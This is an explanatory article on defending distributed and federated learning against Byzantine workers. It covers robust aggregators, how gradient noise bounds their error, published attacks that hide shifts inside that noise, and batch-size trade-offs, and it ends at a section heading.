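# Reducing gradient noise to limit Byzantine attackers in distributed learning

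## Distributed training with faulty or malicious workers

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, processes a share of the training examples, and a central server combines the workers' results. Engineers adopted this approach because datasets and models became too large for single machines. In federated learning, a form of distributed learning, the workers are phones and personal computers. The training examples stay on these devices to keep their owners' data private, and the workers send the server only the results of their computations.

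Some of the workers' results will be wrong. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels among the causes, along with coordinated attacks when outsiders own the machines. Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may send any message, whether through fault or malice. The term comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on agreement among unreliable computers. An honest worker is one that follows the training protocol.

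The usual defence is a robust aggregator, a rule the server uses to combine messages that limits how far a minority of false ones can move the result. False messages can move it further when the honest messages are more widely scattered, because a false message within the scatter looks like any other. One line of research therefore keeps the same rule but reduces the noise in the honest messages, so that a false message has to be closer to them to pass as honest.

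### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector x. The loss measures how badly the model with parameters x performs on the training examples, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves x in small steps against the gradient. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the common arrangement, in which everything happens in synchronous rounds:

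1. The server sends the current parameters x to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker draws b of its m local examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on those b examples, and sends it to the server. This is a stochastic gradient: an estimate, from a few examples, of the gradient on all the worker's data.
3. The server combines the n messages into one vector and subtracts a small multiple of it from x.

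If a worker sends nothing, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model fills in a vector of zeros. The server itself they take to be reliable. In symbols, with gᵢ for the message of worker i, γ for the step size and AGG for the combining rule, the update at round t is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{AGG}(g_1, \dots, g_n).$$

Many systems add momentum. Worker i then keeps a running average of its past stochastic gradients,

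$$u_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\, g_i + \beta\, u_i ,$$

and sends uᵢ in place of the latest gradient. With β = 0.9 the average reaches back over roughly the last ten rounds. Practitioners adopted momentum to speed up training, but it also serves as a defence, because much of the noise of an honest worker cancels over those rounds.

The aim is to minimise the average loss of the honest workers only. If 𝒢 is the set of honest workers and fᵢ the loss of worker i on its own data, the objective is

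$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} f_i(x).$$

The analysis does not use a Byzantine worker's data, and such a worker need not have any. The symbols n, m and b keep their meanings throughout, as do δ, the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, and every symbol introduced below. Notation varies among the original papers, so results that use other letters are converted to the notation here. For instance, Yin and colleagues write m for the number of machines and n for the number of examples on each, the reverse of the usage here.

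### What the attackers can do

The standard attacker model places few limits on Byzantine workers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) assumes that a fixed set of at most δn workers may send any vector in any round, collude, and know the states of all other workers. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the attackers know the server's combining rule. Few real attackers could know this much, but the model is this strong so that a guarantee against it also holds against a broken memory chip or an unskilled attacker, and nobody has to predict which will occur.

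The fraction of Byzantine workers, δ, must stay below one half. A Byzantine majority could follow the protocol exactly on invented data, and the server would have no reason to trust the honest minority instead. The same workers must also remain Byzantine throughout training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, point out that if a different group could turn Byzantine in every round, no algorithm would converge to the optimum. They suggest registering all participants in advance to guard against workers that pose as somebody else or as several workers at once.

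The server has to act on messages it cannot verify. Distributed systems classically mask failures through replication, where every machine carries out the same computation and the machines compare results. Blanchard and colleagues considered this for machine learning and rejected it. If every worker repeats every gradient computation, the benefit of dividing the work is lost. If the workers only agree on an update that one of them proposes, they still cannot tell whether it came from real data.

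### Why plain averaging fails

Most systems that ignore the threat average the workers' messages, and a single attacker can make that average useless. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest case. The attacker adds up the messages of all the other workers and sends the negative of that sum. The average is then zero, so the update leaves x unchanged. If the attacker repeats this every round, the model never learns.

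Suppose a server trains a model with one parameter by averaging the gradients from five workers. Four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 1.0. If the fifth worker sends −4.0, the average of all five is 0 and the model doesn't change. If the fifth worker sends −9.0, the average is −1.0, and the server takes a step as large as the honest workers' average would give, but in the opposite direction.

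Blanchard and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the average of n messages equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other messages. The same method, adjusted for the weights, works against any fixed weighted sum that gives the attacker a nonzero weight, so reweighting the workers does not solve the problem unless the server already knows whom to exclude.

This attack requires knowledge of the other messages, but an attacker without that knowledge can swamp the average just as well by sending an enormous vector in any direction. Grigorii Malinovskii's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), calls simple averaging "catastrophically fragile" for this reason. An enormous vector is easy to spot, but Yin and colleagues warn that a few Byzantine machines can also do significant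 harm with moderate values, which are much harder to detect.

### Four robust aggregators

The obvious repair is to pick the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one attacker but fails against two or more. Blanchard and colleagues describe an attack in which all the attackers but one send vectors far away, dragging the centre of all the messages out of the honest region. The last attacker sends a vector at that displaced centre, and the server picks it. A usable rule has to limit the influence of distant messages, and the literature on noise reduction relies mostly on four rules that do.

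- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the ordinary median of the n values that the workers sent.
- The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to all n messages is smallest, with plain distances rather than squared ones.
- Krum returns one of the messages unchanged, namely the one with the smallest summed squared distance to its n − δn − 2 nearest neighbours.
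- Centered clipping starts from a reference point, usually the previous round's result, shortens to a fixed length τ every message's deviation that exceeds it, and adds the average of the deviations to the reference point.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017) made early use of the geometric median in this setting in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applying it to averages over groups of workers rather than to single messages. Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, and Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centered clipping in *Learning from History*.

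On the five messages above, with −4.0 from the attacker, both medians and Krum return 1.0, which happens to be the honest average. Centered clipping with reference point 1.0 and τ = 0.5 cuts the attacker's deviation from −5.0 to −0.5 and returns 0.9. Sending such an extreme value therefore has little effect on the result. An attacker who understands this will instead send a value that an honest worker might well have sent, and how much that shifts the result depends on how far apart the honest values are.

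### Two reasons why honest workers disagree

Honest workers send different gradients partly because they draw examples at random and partly because they hold different data. Noise-reduction methods shrink only the differences caused by random sampling.

Suppose again that the model has one parameter x, and let the loss on an example with value a be ½(x − a)². The gradient on that example is x − a. Let x currently be 5, and let workers A and B both hold the same two examples, with values 0 and 2. If each draws one example at random, A might draw the 0 and send 5 while B draws the 2 and sends 3, so they disagree even though their data are identical. If each averaged the gradients over both examples, both would send 4.

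If B instead holds the values 6 and 8, its gradient over all its data is −2, while A's is still 4. The two gradients are further apart than before, and more computation won't bring them closer because each is already exact for a different dataset.

Sampling variance, σ², measures the disagreement that comes from drawing. It is the expected squared distance between the gradient on one randomly drawn example and the full local gradient, the gradient over all of that worker's data:

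$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_{i,j}(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 ,$$

where f with the indices i and j is the loss of worker i on its example j. Heterogeneity, ζ², measures the disagreement that comes from the data. It is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' full local gradients and the average of those gradients:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

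In the example, σ² is 1 in both cases, while ζ² is 0 when A and B have the same data and 9 when they do not. Wu and colleagues call σ² inner variation and ζ² outer variation. In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues also note that a larger batch size b does not make workers' gradients more alike when the workers hold different kinds of data.

Both formulas use an inequality because theorems usually require one bound that holds at every x. In ordinary linear regression, typically no finite σ² does this, because the scatter of single-example gradients grows without limit as x moves away from the solution. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, regard the assumption of a finite σ² as very restrictive and prove their results without it. They still keep a bound on ζ², and some such bound seems hard to avoid, because if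 honest workers' data could differ without limit, an honest worker with unusual examples would be indistinguishable from an attacker.

The size of ζ² depends on who owns the data. In a data centre, the operator can distribute the examples among the workers at random, which makes their datasets nearly interchangeable. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that ζ² = 0 is realistic for open collaborations, where volunteers donate computing power and every worker can fetch examples from the whole dataset. Assuming ζ² = 0 is not realistic for phones, because each phone's dataset reflects one person's habits.

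### What the theorems assume

A worker's data may be a fixed collection or an endless supply. In a finite-sum problem worker i holds m examples, its loss is the average over them,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{i,j}(x),$$

and it can compute its full local gradient exactly by going through all m. With streaming data the loss is an expectation over a probability distribution from which new examples keep arriving, and no amount of work yields the exact gradient. A method that needs an occasional exact gradient, or a stored gradient for every example, only makes sense for finite sums. Exactness there also has a limited meaning, since it refers to the training examples and not to the population they came from.

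Almost every result assumes smoothness. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

This property lets workers reuse old gradients. If x has moved only a little since a worker computed a gradient, the gradient on the same example has also changed only a little, so the old one needs only a small correction.

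Strong convexity describes a loss shaped like a bowl with sides that curve upward at least as fast as a parabola. For some μ > 0, every x and every step v away from it,

$$f(x+v) \ge f(x) + \langle v,\, \nabla f(x)\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|v\|^2 .$$

Such a loss has exactly one minimiser. Garrigos and Gower (2023) note in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that adding a positive multiple of ‖x‖² to any convex loss makes it strongly convex. Ridge regression does this. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and even least-squares losses can fail to be. For example, ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² is zero everywhere on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so it has no single minimiser.

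The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PŁ condition, is weaker and covers that case. With f* for the smallest value of the loss, it requires

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(f(x) - f^*) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

which means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. The two-parameter loss above satisfies it with μ = 2. Every strongly convex loss satisfies it, and so do some losses that are not convex, such as x² + 3 sin² x. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on the condition ten years after they gave it its present name. Its attraction is that, for a smooth loss, gradient descent with exact gradients still converges linearly under it, meaning that the gap f(x) − f* shrinks by at least a constant factor in every step.

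Garrigos and Gower also report the complaints that the PŁ condition is hard to verify for a given loss and that the sum of two PŁ losses need not be PŁ. The second complaint matters for distributed training, where f is an average of the workers' losses. Even if each fᵢ satisfies the condition, f may not, so the theorems assume that f itself does. Garrigos and Gower add that logistic losses typically satisfy the inequality on every bounded region but not on the whole space.

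For a smooth loss without strong convexity or the PŁ condition, the theorems give a weaker guarantee. They bound the expected value of ‖∇f(x)‖², which shows that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the model at that point may not be good. Theorems that assume either condition bound f(x) − f* or the distance to the minimiser, so the error figures from the two kinds of theorem are not directly comparable.

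## How an aggregator's error grows with gradient variance

If an attacker has to send plausible values, the damage depends on how much the honest workers disagree. Karimireddy and colleagues made this precise in *Learning from History* by defining what a robust aggregator should achieve. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)n of the n messages come from honest workers, that these messages are independent random vectors, and that any two of them satisfy

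$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i - g_j\|^2 \le \rho^2 .$$

Let ḡ be the average of the honest messages, which the server would compute if it knew whom to trust. A rule AGG is a (δ, c)-robust aggregator if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{AGG}(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2 .$$

The vector inside the norm is the aggregation error, and c is a constant that depends on the rule. The rule must return the honest average exactly when there are no attackers (δ = 0) or when all honest messages are identical (ρ = 0). The second case is easy because the identical messages form a majority. Otherwise, halving ρ² halves the error that the definition permits.

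The bound on the aggregation error does not depend on the number of workers. Adding workers makes an average of honest messages more accurate, but it lowers the bound only if it also reduces the fraction of attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centered clipping meets the definition for δ up to 0.1 with c = 4000, a constant they did not try to reduce.

### Why no rule can do better

A limit of ρ² on the average squared distance between honest messages does not guarantee a squared error as small as order δ²ρ², because a few honest messages may still lie far from the rest, and attackers can imitate those few. The smaller error would be possible if every honest message were certain to lie within ρ of a known point. The server could then shorten all longer deviations from that point to ρ and take the average, and attackers making up a fraction δ of the workers could move the result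 by only about δρ.

With 50 workers, δ = 0.2 and ρ = 1, a server can receive the same list of numbers in two situations that have different correct averages. In the first, all 50 workers are honest, and each sends 2.24 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, perhaps because one example in ten is unusual. About five workers send 2.24, and the correct average is about 0.22. In the second, every honest worker sends 0, five attackers send 2.24, and the correct average is 0. The server is wrong in the second situation if it returns 0.22, in the first if it returns 0, and in both if it returns a value in between.

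In the general version of the argument, the unusual value is ρ/√δ and its probability is δ/2. The two correct answers are ρ√δ/2 and 0, so their squared difference is δρ²/4. With probability at least one half, no more than δn workers send the unusual value, so there are enough attackers to reproduce the list exactly. In at least one of the two situations, every rule therefore has an expected squared error of Ω(δρ²), meaning at least a constant multiple of δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues state the bound as δρ², but the proof supports only a smaller constant multiple of it.

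The lower bound therefore matches the upper bound up to constants. A better aggregation rule can improve c but not the dependence on δ and ρ², at least if it uses only the current round's messages. The system's operator usually cannot choose δ, so the remaining way to reduce the error is to reduce ρ².

### From sampling variance to distance between messages

For workers with identical data, ρ² follows directly from the sampling variance. The stochastic gradients of two such workers, i and j, have the same expected value, ∇f(x). Subtracting it from both and expanding the square gives

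$$\mathbb{E}\|g_i - g_j\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_i - \nabla f(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_j - \nabla f(x)\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle g_i - \nabla f(x),\, g_j - \nabla f(x)\rangle .$$

The last term is zero because the workers draw their examples independently and neither gradient is off in any particular direction on average. Each of the other two terms is at most σ²/b, since averaging over b independent draws divides the variance by b. Hence

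$$\rho^2 \le \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}, \qquad \text{and the squared aggregation error is at most } \frac{2c\,\delta\,\sigma^2}{b}.$$

If the workers hold different data, heterogeneity adds a further term to ρ².

Suppose σ² = 100, δ = 0.2 and c = 1. With a batch size of b = 1, the bound on the squared error is 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40, so the error may be as long as √40, about 6.3. If the gradient's squared norm is 4, its length is only 2. An error longer than the gradient can reverse the update. If the error is shorter, the sum of the two still has a positive inner product with the gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss. The bound is 40/b, which equals 4 at b = 10, so it falls below the gradient's squared norm only when b is greater than 10.

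The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a minimum. Once its squared norm has fallen to 0.04, the same calculation requires batches above 1,000.

Ordinary sampling noise is a much smaller problem here. If the 0.2 means 10 attackers among 50 workers, the average of the 40 honest messages at b = 1 has an expected squared distance of at most 100/40 = 2.5 from the true gradient. This noise also points in a new random direction every round, so it largely cancels over time. Attackers, however, can choose the direction of the aggregation error and keep it the same from round to round.

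The choice c = 1 only keeps the numbers simple. With the proven constant for centered clipping, c = 4000, and δ = 0.1, the bound is 80,000/b, and b would have to exceed 20,000. This makes the bound impractical for choosing a batch size. A constant this large reflects the proof more than the rule, and the useful part of the result is that the bound is proportional to σ²/b.

### The geometric median

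Wu and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for the geometric median, and their proof is short enough to outline. Let eᵢ be the difference between message i and the true gradient ∇f(x), and let y be the difference between the geometric median and ∇f(x). The geometric median has the smallest summed distance to all messages, so its sum is no larger than that of the true gradient:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - e_i\| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|e_i\| .$$

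By the triangle inequality, ‖y − eᵢ‖ is at least ‖y‖ − ‖eᵢ‖, and it is also at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖y‖. Use the first inequality for the honest workers and the second for the Byzantine ones. The terms ‖eᵢ‖ of the Byzantine workers then appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$(1-2\delta)\,n\,\|y\| \le 2 \sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \|e_i\| .$$

However enormous the attackers' messages were, they have dropped out. There are (1 − δ)n honest workers, so dividing by (1 − 2δ)n shows that ‖y‖ is at most C times the mean of ‖eᵢ‖ over the honest workers, with

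$$C = \frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta} .$$

It remains to square both sides, use the fact that the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares, and take expectations. For batches of size b the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{AGG}(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \le C^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + \zeta^2\right).$$

C is 2.67 at δ = 0.2 and 6 at δ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

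At δ = 0 it is 2, so even with no attackers the bound is 4σ²/b for workers with identical data. The plain average of n honest messages would have a squared error of only σ²/(bn). Slack in the triangle inequality explains only part of this gap. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of honest workers who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1, so their squared error is 1 no matter how many workers take part. Therefore, none of the three satisfies the (δ, c) definition when used alone.

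The same thing can happen on real data. Karimireddy and colleagues removed examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, so that each class had half as many examples as the one before. They shuffled the images and divided them among 16 honest workers, with a batch size of 1. Training with either median stalled at about 75% accuracy, which is the share of examples in the two most common classes. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so the medians stayed near those of the common classes and in effect discarded those of the rare ones. Training with centered clipping did not stall at this level. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that medians and Krum may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian and therefore symmetric.

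### Krum's variance condition

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works only as long as the noise is small compared with the gradient. For workers with identical data and f = δn attackers, with 2f + 2 < n, their condition is

$$\eta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt b} < \|\nabla f(x)\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

(In the original, the total variance is dσ², where d is the number of parameters. Here σ² is already the total.) Under this condition, the expected output of Krum lies within ησ/√b of the true gradient. This distance is less than the gradient's length, so the expected update points downhill, as in the worked example.

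The difficult part of the proof is the case where Krum selects an attacker's message. That message's score, the sum of its squared distances to its neighbours, can't exceed any honest message's score. An honest message's score may itself include distances to attackers' messages. But each message has f + 1 others that are not among its neighbours, and only f workers are attackers, so at least one honest message is farther away than every neighbour. Distances between honest messages therefore limit the selected message's score, and those distances depend on σ²/b.

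The factor η is large and, for fixed δ, roughly proportional to n, so adding workers makes the condition harder to meet. With δ = 0.2, η² is about 386 for 50 workers and about 27,800 for 500. This growth comes from the analysis. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) studies a slightly adapted Krum and bounds its squared distance from the honest average by 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest messages' mean squared distance from that average. For δ = 0.2, this multiple is 8 for any number of workers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) lowers the leading 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, so there is apparently little left to gain from this line of proof.

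The guarantees compare as follows for the worked example, where σ² = 100, δ = 0.2 and the squared gradient norm is 4.

| Guarantee | Bound on squared error | Batch size must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| (δ, c)-robust aggregator with c = 1 | 40/b | 10 |
| Geometric median, Wu and colleagues | 711/b | 178 |
| Adapted Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* | 800/b | 200 |
| Krum with n = 50, Blanchard and colleagues | 38,600/b | 9,600 |

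The rows use slightly different definitions of error, since some theorems bound the distance to the true gradient and others bound the distance to the honest average. All four bounds are proportional to σ²/b. According to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), every state-of-the-art rule based only on robust statistics needs a limit on the ratio of variance to gradient norm, because a Byzantine minority controls the result when the honest majority appears random.

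### Shifts hidden inside the noise

So far this is a matter of upper bounds and one artificial example. Attacks published in 2019 turned the noise into a practical weapon. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed that all attackers send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by a modest amount in every parameter. For parameter j, let μⱼ be the mean of the honest values and sⱼ their standard deviation. The attackers send

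$$\mu_j + z\,s_j$$

or, to push the other way, μⱼ − z sⱼ. They need not see the honest messages, because when all workers draw from the same data the attackers can estimate μⱼ and sⱼ from their own honest gradients.

The attackers should choose the largest z that still lets them control the median. If 12 of 50 workers are attackers, a majority is 26, so the attackers need 14 of the 38 honest workers to have values further out than their own. A fraction 24/38 ≈ 0.632 of the standard normal distribution must therefore lie below z, which gives z ≈ 0.34. On average, 24 honest values then lie below the attackers' value and 14 above it, so the median of all 50 is the value that the attackers sent.

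In the first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper, the formula divides by all 50 workers instead of the 38 honest ones, which gives 36/50 = 0.72 and z ≈ 0.58. The right denominator is 38, because the 14 workers can come only from the honest ones. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, also wrote the formula with the number of honest workers in the denominator. For the paper's own example of 24 attackers among 50 workers, the first version gives z = 1.75, while the corrected fraction, 24/26, gives about 1.43.

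The attackers choose z, but sⱼ depends on the honest workers' noise and falls as 1/√b. If a parameter's honest values have a standard deviation of 1 at b = 1, the attackers can shift the median by 0.34. At b = 100 the standard deviation is 0.1 and the shift is 0.034. Over all parameters, the squared length of the shift is z²σ²/b. With σ² = 100 and b = 1 this is about 11.3, which is more than the squared gradient norm of 4 in the worked example, so the attackers could reverse the update. At b = 10 it is 1.1, which is too small to reverse the update. The (δ, c) bound with c = 1 and δ = 12/50 is 48 at b = 1, so this simple attack reaches nearly a quarter of the bound.

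Krum does no better against this attack. In a model with many parameters, two honest messages at b = 1 have a squared distance of about 2σ² = 200. An attacker's message contains no random noise, so its squared distance from an honest message is only about 100 + 11.3. Its distance from the other attackers' messages is 0. For each message, Krum adds up the squared distances to the 36 nearest neighbours, then picks the message with the smallest sum. An attacker's neighbours are 11 other attackers and 25 honest workers, and its sum is about 2,800. An honest worker's neighbours are 12 attackers and 24 honest workers, and its sum is about 6,100, so Krum picks an attacker's message. Larger batches would shrink all these distances by the same factor, so Krum would still pick an attacker's message, but that message would be closer to the honest mean and do less harm.

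Baruch and colleagues first measured how large a shift has to be to do harm. They had every worker shift every parameter by the same number of standard deviations, with no defence on the server. (Their workers sent locally updated parameters instead of gradients.) A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs. The researchers attribute the larger drop to workers disagreeing more on the harder task, which makes the same number of standard deviations a larger shift.

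With 20% attackers and z = 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 66% of its unattacked value under Krum and by 45% under a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging, which dilutes the attackers' shift in proportion to their number, whereas Krum may apply the full shift. A server still can't use plain averaging, since one attacker could ruin the result by sending an enormous value. z = 1 is about four times what the corrected formula gives for that many attackers, so the formula appears to understate how large a shift can succeed, at least on these small networks.

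One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, playing devil's advocate, asked whether its message was a tautology, since it showed that defences fail when the conditions in their theorems don't hold. The reviewer wanted to know more about which condition had failed, and suggested that the variance among honest workers might be too high for robust statistics to work. Krum's variance condition supports that suggestion, because it requires batches of thousands in the worked example, while Baruch and colleagues trained their MNIST model with a batch size of 83.

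### Reversing the direction of the update

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that bounding the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient does not always keep the update pointing in a useful direction. When the true gradient is shorter than that distance, the inner product of the two can be negative, and the update can raise the loss. The paper's attack, inner-product manipulation, tries to make the inner product negative by having the attackers send the honest average multiplied by a negative number.

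In their smallest example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The attack is crude, but it works because one honest value is negative. If the noise were low enough to keep all three honest values positive, the median would be positive too.

Against Krum, the attackers all send the same small negative multiple of the honest average, which lies just across the origin from that average. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, this point is near many honest messages. The attackers' messages are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, Xie and colleagues broke the coordinate-wise median with 12 attackers and Krum with 11.

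*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses the two attacks in the same form: every attacker sends the average gradient plus a multiple of an attack vector. In the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the vector consists of the negative standard deviations, so reducing the noise directly reduces the attackers' deviation from the honest mean. In inner-product manipulation, the vector is the negative of the average gradient, which does not depend on the noise level, but the noise still determines whether the attack succeeds against the aggregator.

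For the coordinate-wise median, Xie and colleagues proved a threshold. If the attackers are just short of a majority, they can make the expected update point uphill whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller in size than

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{(1-\delta)n - 1}} ,$$

where s is a lower bound on the standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate. With 12 attackers among 25 workers this is 0.29 s. A batch of 100 divides s by 10 and the threshold with it, so training can come ten times closer to a point where the gradient is zero before the attack is certain to be available. But with any fixed batch size s stays above zero, and as training converges the gradient eventually falls below the threshold.

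## Larger batches on each worker

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to have each honest worker average over more examples. Doubling the batch size b halves the sampling variance σ²/b, so attackers can deviate less before their gradients stand out from the honest ones. The aggregator stays the same, workers don't need to store anything from earlier rounds, and the method works for both streaming data and fixed datasets.

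The price is computation. Let C be the number of single-example gradients that the honest workers together can afford over the whole of training. There are (1 − δ)n honest workers and each computes b gradients per round, so training lasts

$$T = \frac{C}{b\,n\,(1-\delta)}$$

rounds, and a batch twice as large leaves half as many updates. Suppose 8 workers share 50,000 training images, 6,250 each, and train for 160 epochs, meaning 160 passes over the data. With b = 32 the server makes 31,250 updates, and with b = 1,024 it makes about 977. If every worker used all 6,250 of its images in every round, the sampling noise would vanish, but the server would make only 160 updates.

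No single batch size suits the whole of training either. In the earlier worked example, b had to exceed 10 when the squared gradient norm was 4, and 1,000 once it fell to 0.04. Using a batch of 1,000 from the start wastes most of the early computation, and 10 is too small later. The analysis below nevertheless keeps b fixed.

### The batch size that minimises the bound

Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out which b makes the best use of a fixed budget C. They assume that all workers draw from the same data distribution, so ζ² = 0, that honest workers send momentum, and that the server uses a (δ, c)-robust aggregator. Karimireddy and colleagues had already bounded the error of this method in *Learning from History*. With F₀ for the initial gap, an upper limit on f(x₀) − f*, the average of E‖∇f(x)‖² over T rounds is at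 most

$$\frac{32\,LF_0}{T} + 20\,V + 16\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{3c\delta V}{b}} + 16\sqrt{10\,LF_0V}, \qquad \text{where } V = \frac{(1+c\delta n)\,\sigma^2}{Tbn}.$$

The product Tbn equals C/(1 − δ), which does not depend on b. Replacing T therefore leaves only two terms that change with the batch size:

$$U(b) = A_0 + \frac{A_1}{\sqrt b} + A_2\, b,$$

$$A_1 = 16\,\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{3c\delta(1+c\delta n)(1-\delta)}{C}}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{32\,LF_0\,n(1-\delta)}{C}.$$

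The term A₁/√b falls as batches grow. It comes from the first rounds, when momentum has not yet averaged out the noise and attackers can exploit all of it. The term A₂b rises because larger batches leave fewer updates to close the initial gap. A₀ contains everything that depends only on the total number of gradients, regardless of how the workers divide them into rounds.

For δ > 0 the second derivative of U, ¾A₁b^(−5/2), is positive, so U has a single minimum. Setting the first derivative to zero gives b* = (A₁/2A₂)^(2/3), or written out

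$$b^* = \left[\frac{3\,c\,\delta\,(1+c\delta n)\,\sigma^4\, C}{16\,L^2F_0^2\,n^2\,(1-\delta)}\right]^{1/3}.$$

The best whole number is one of the two next to b*.

With n = 8, c = 1 and C fixed, going from one attacker to three about doubles b*. The part of the formula that depends on δ, δ(1 + 8δ)/(1 − δ), rises from 0.286 to 2.4, a factor of 8.4, and b* rises by the cube root of that, 2.03. C counts only honest workers' gradients, so if the two additional attackers were previously honest members of the same eight, C falls to 5/7 of its value and b* rises by a factor of only 1.82.

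Because of the cube root, b* also grows slowly with the computation budget. With eight times the budget, the best batch size doubles and the number of updates quadruples. The best batch size depends more strongly on gradient noise, growing as the two-thirds power of σ².

As δ approaches zero, so does b*. Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as advice to use tiny batches when there are no attackers. Very small batches require many rounds of communication and leave most of a graphics processor idle.

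### An upper bound and not the error itself

b* minimises U(b), which is a limit on the error and may lie far above it. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, the first version of the work, claimed to show in theory and experiment that "the optimal batch size" increases with the fraction of attackers. For publication at ICLR 2024 they changed the title, and the claim now concerns the batch size "corresponding to the tightest theoretical upper bound". They also added that a smaller U(b) does not necessarily give better results in practice, only a better worst-case guarantee. The formula for b* is the same in both versions, and so are the accuracies in the main experiment.

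The more cautious wording is right because the bound U changes fairly little with b. With three attackers among eight workers, c = 1, σ² = 100, L = F₀ = 1 and C = 5 million, b* is 706. U is 0.57 at b = 32 and 0.43 at b = 706, and it rounds to 0.43 everywhere between 512 and 1,024. Most of that 0.43 is A₀, which no choice of b can lower. With a larger budget C, the choice matters even less, because A₀ shrinks like C^(−1/2) while the rest of U(b*) shrinks faster, like C^(−2/3).

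The absolute size of b* also depends heavily on c. Raising c from 1 to 4000, the constant proven for centered clipping, makes b* 200 times as large at δ = 1/8. With the same σ², L and F₀ and a budget of 7 million, b* rises from 388 to about 78,000, more than twelve times the number of images each of the eight workers above would hold. However, the proof for centered clipping only covers δ up to 0.1, so it does not apply to one attacker in eight.

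Krum and the two medians don't satisfy the (δ, c) definition on their own, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Yang and colleagues deal with this by switching to the criterion from *Fixing by Mixing*, which limits the squared aggregation error to κ times the honest messages' mean squared distance from their average. Krum and both medians satisfy it. The formula for b* keeps its form if

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$$

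replaces cδ, and Yang and colleagues prove that b* still increases with δ for all three rules. The direction of the effect is therefore on firmer ground than any particular value of b*.

### Eight workers training on CIFAR-10

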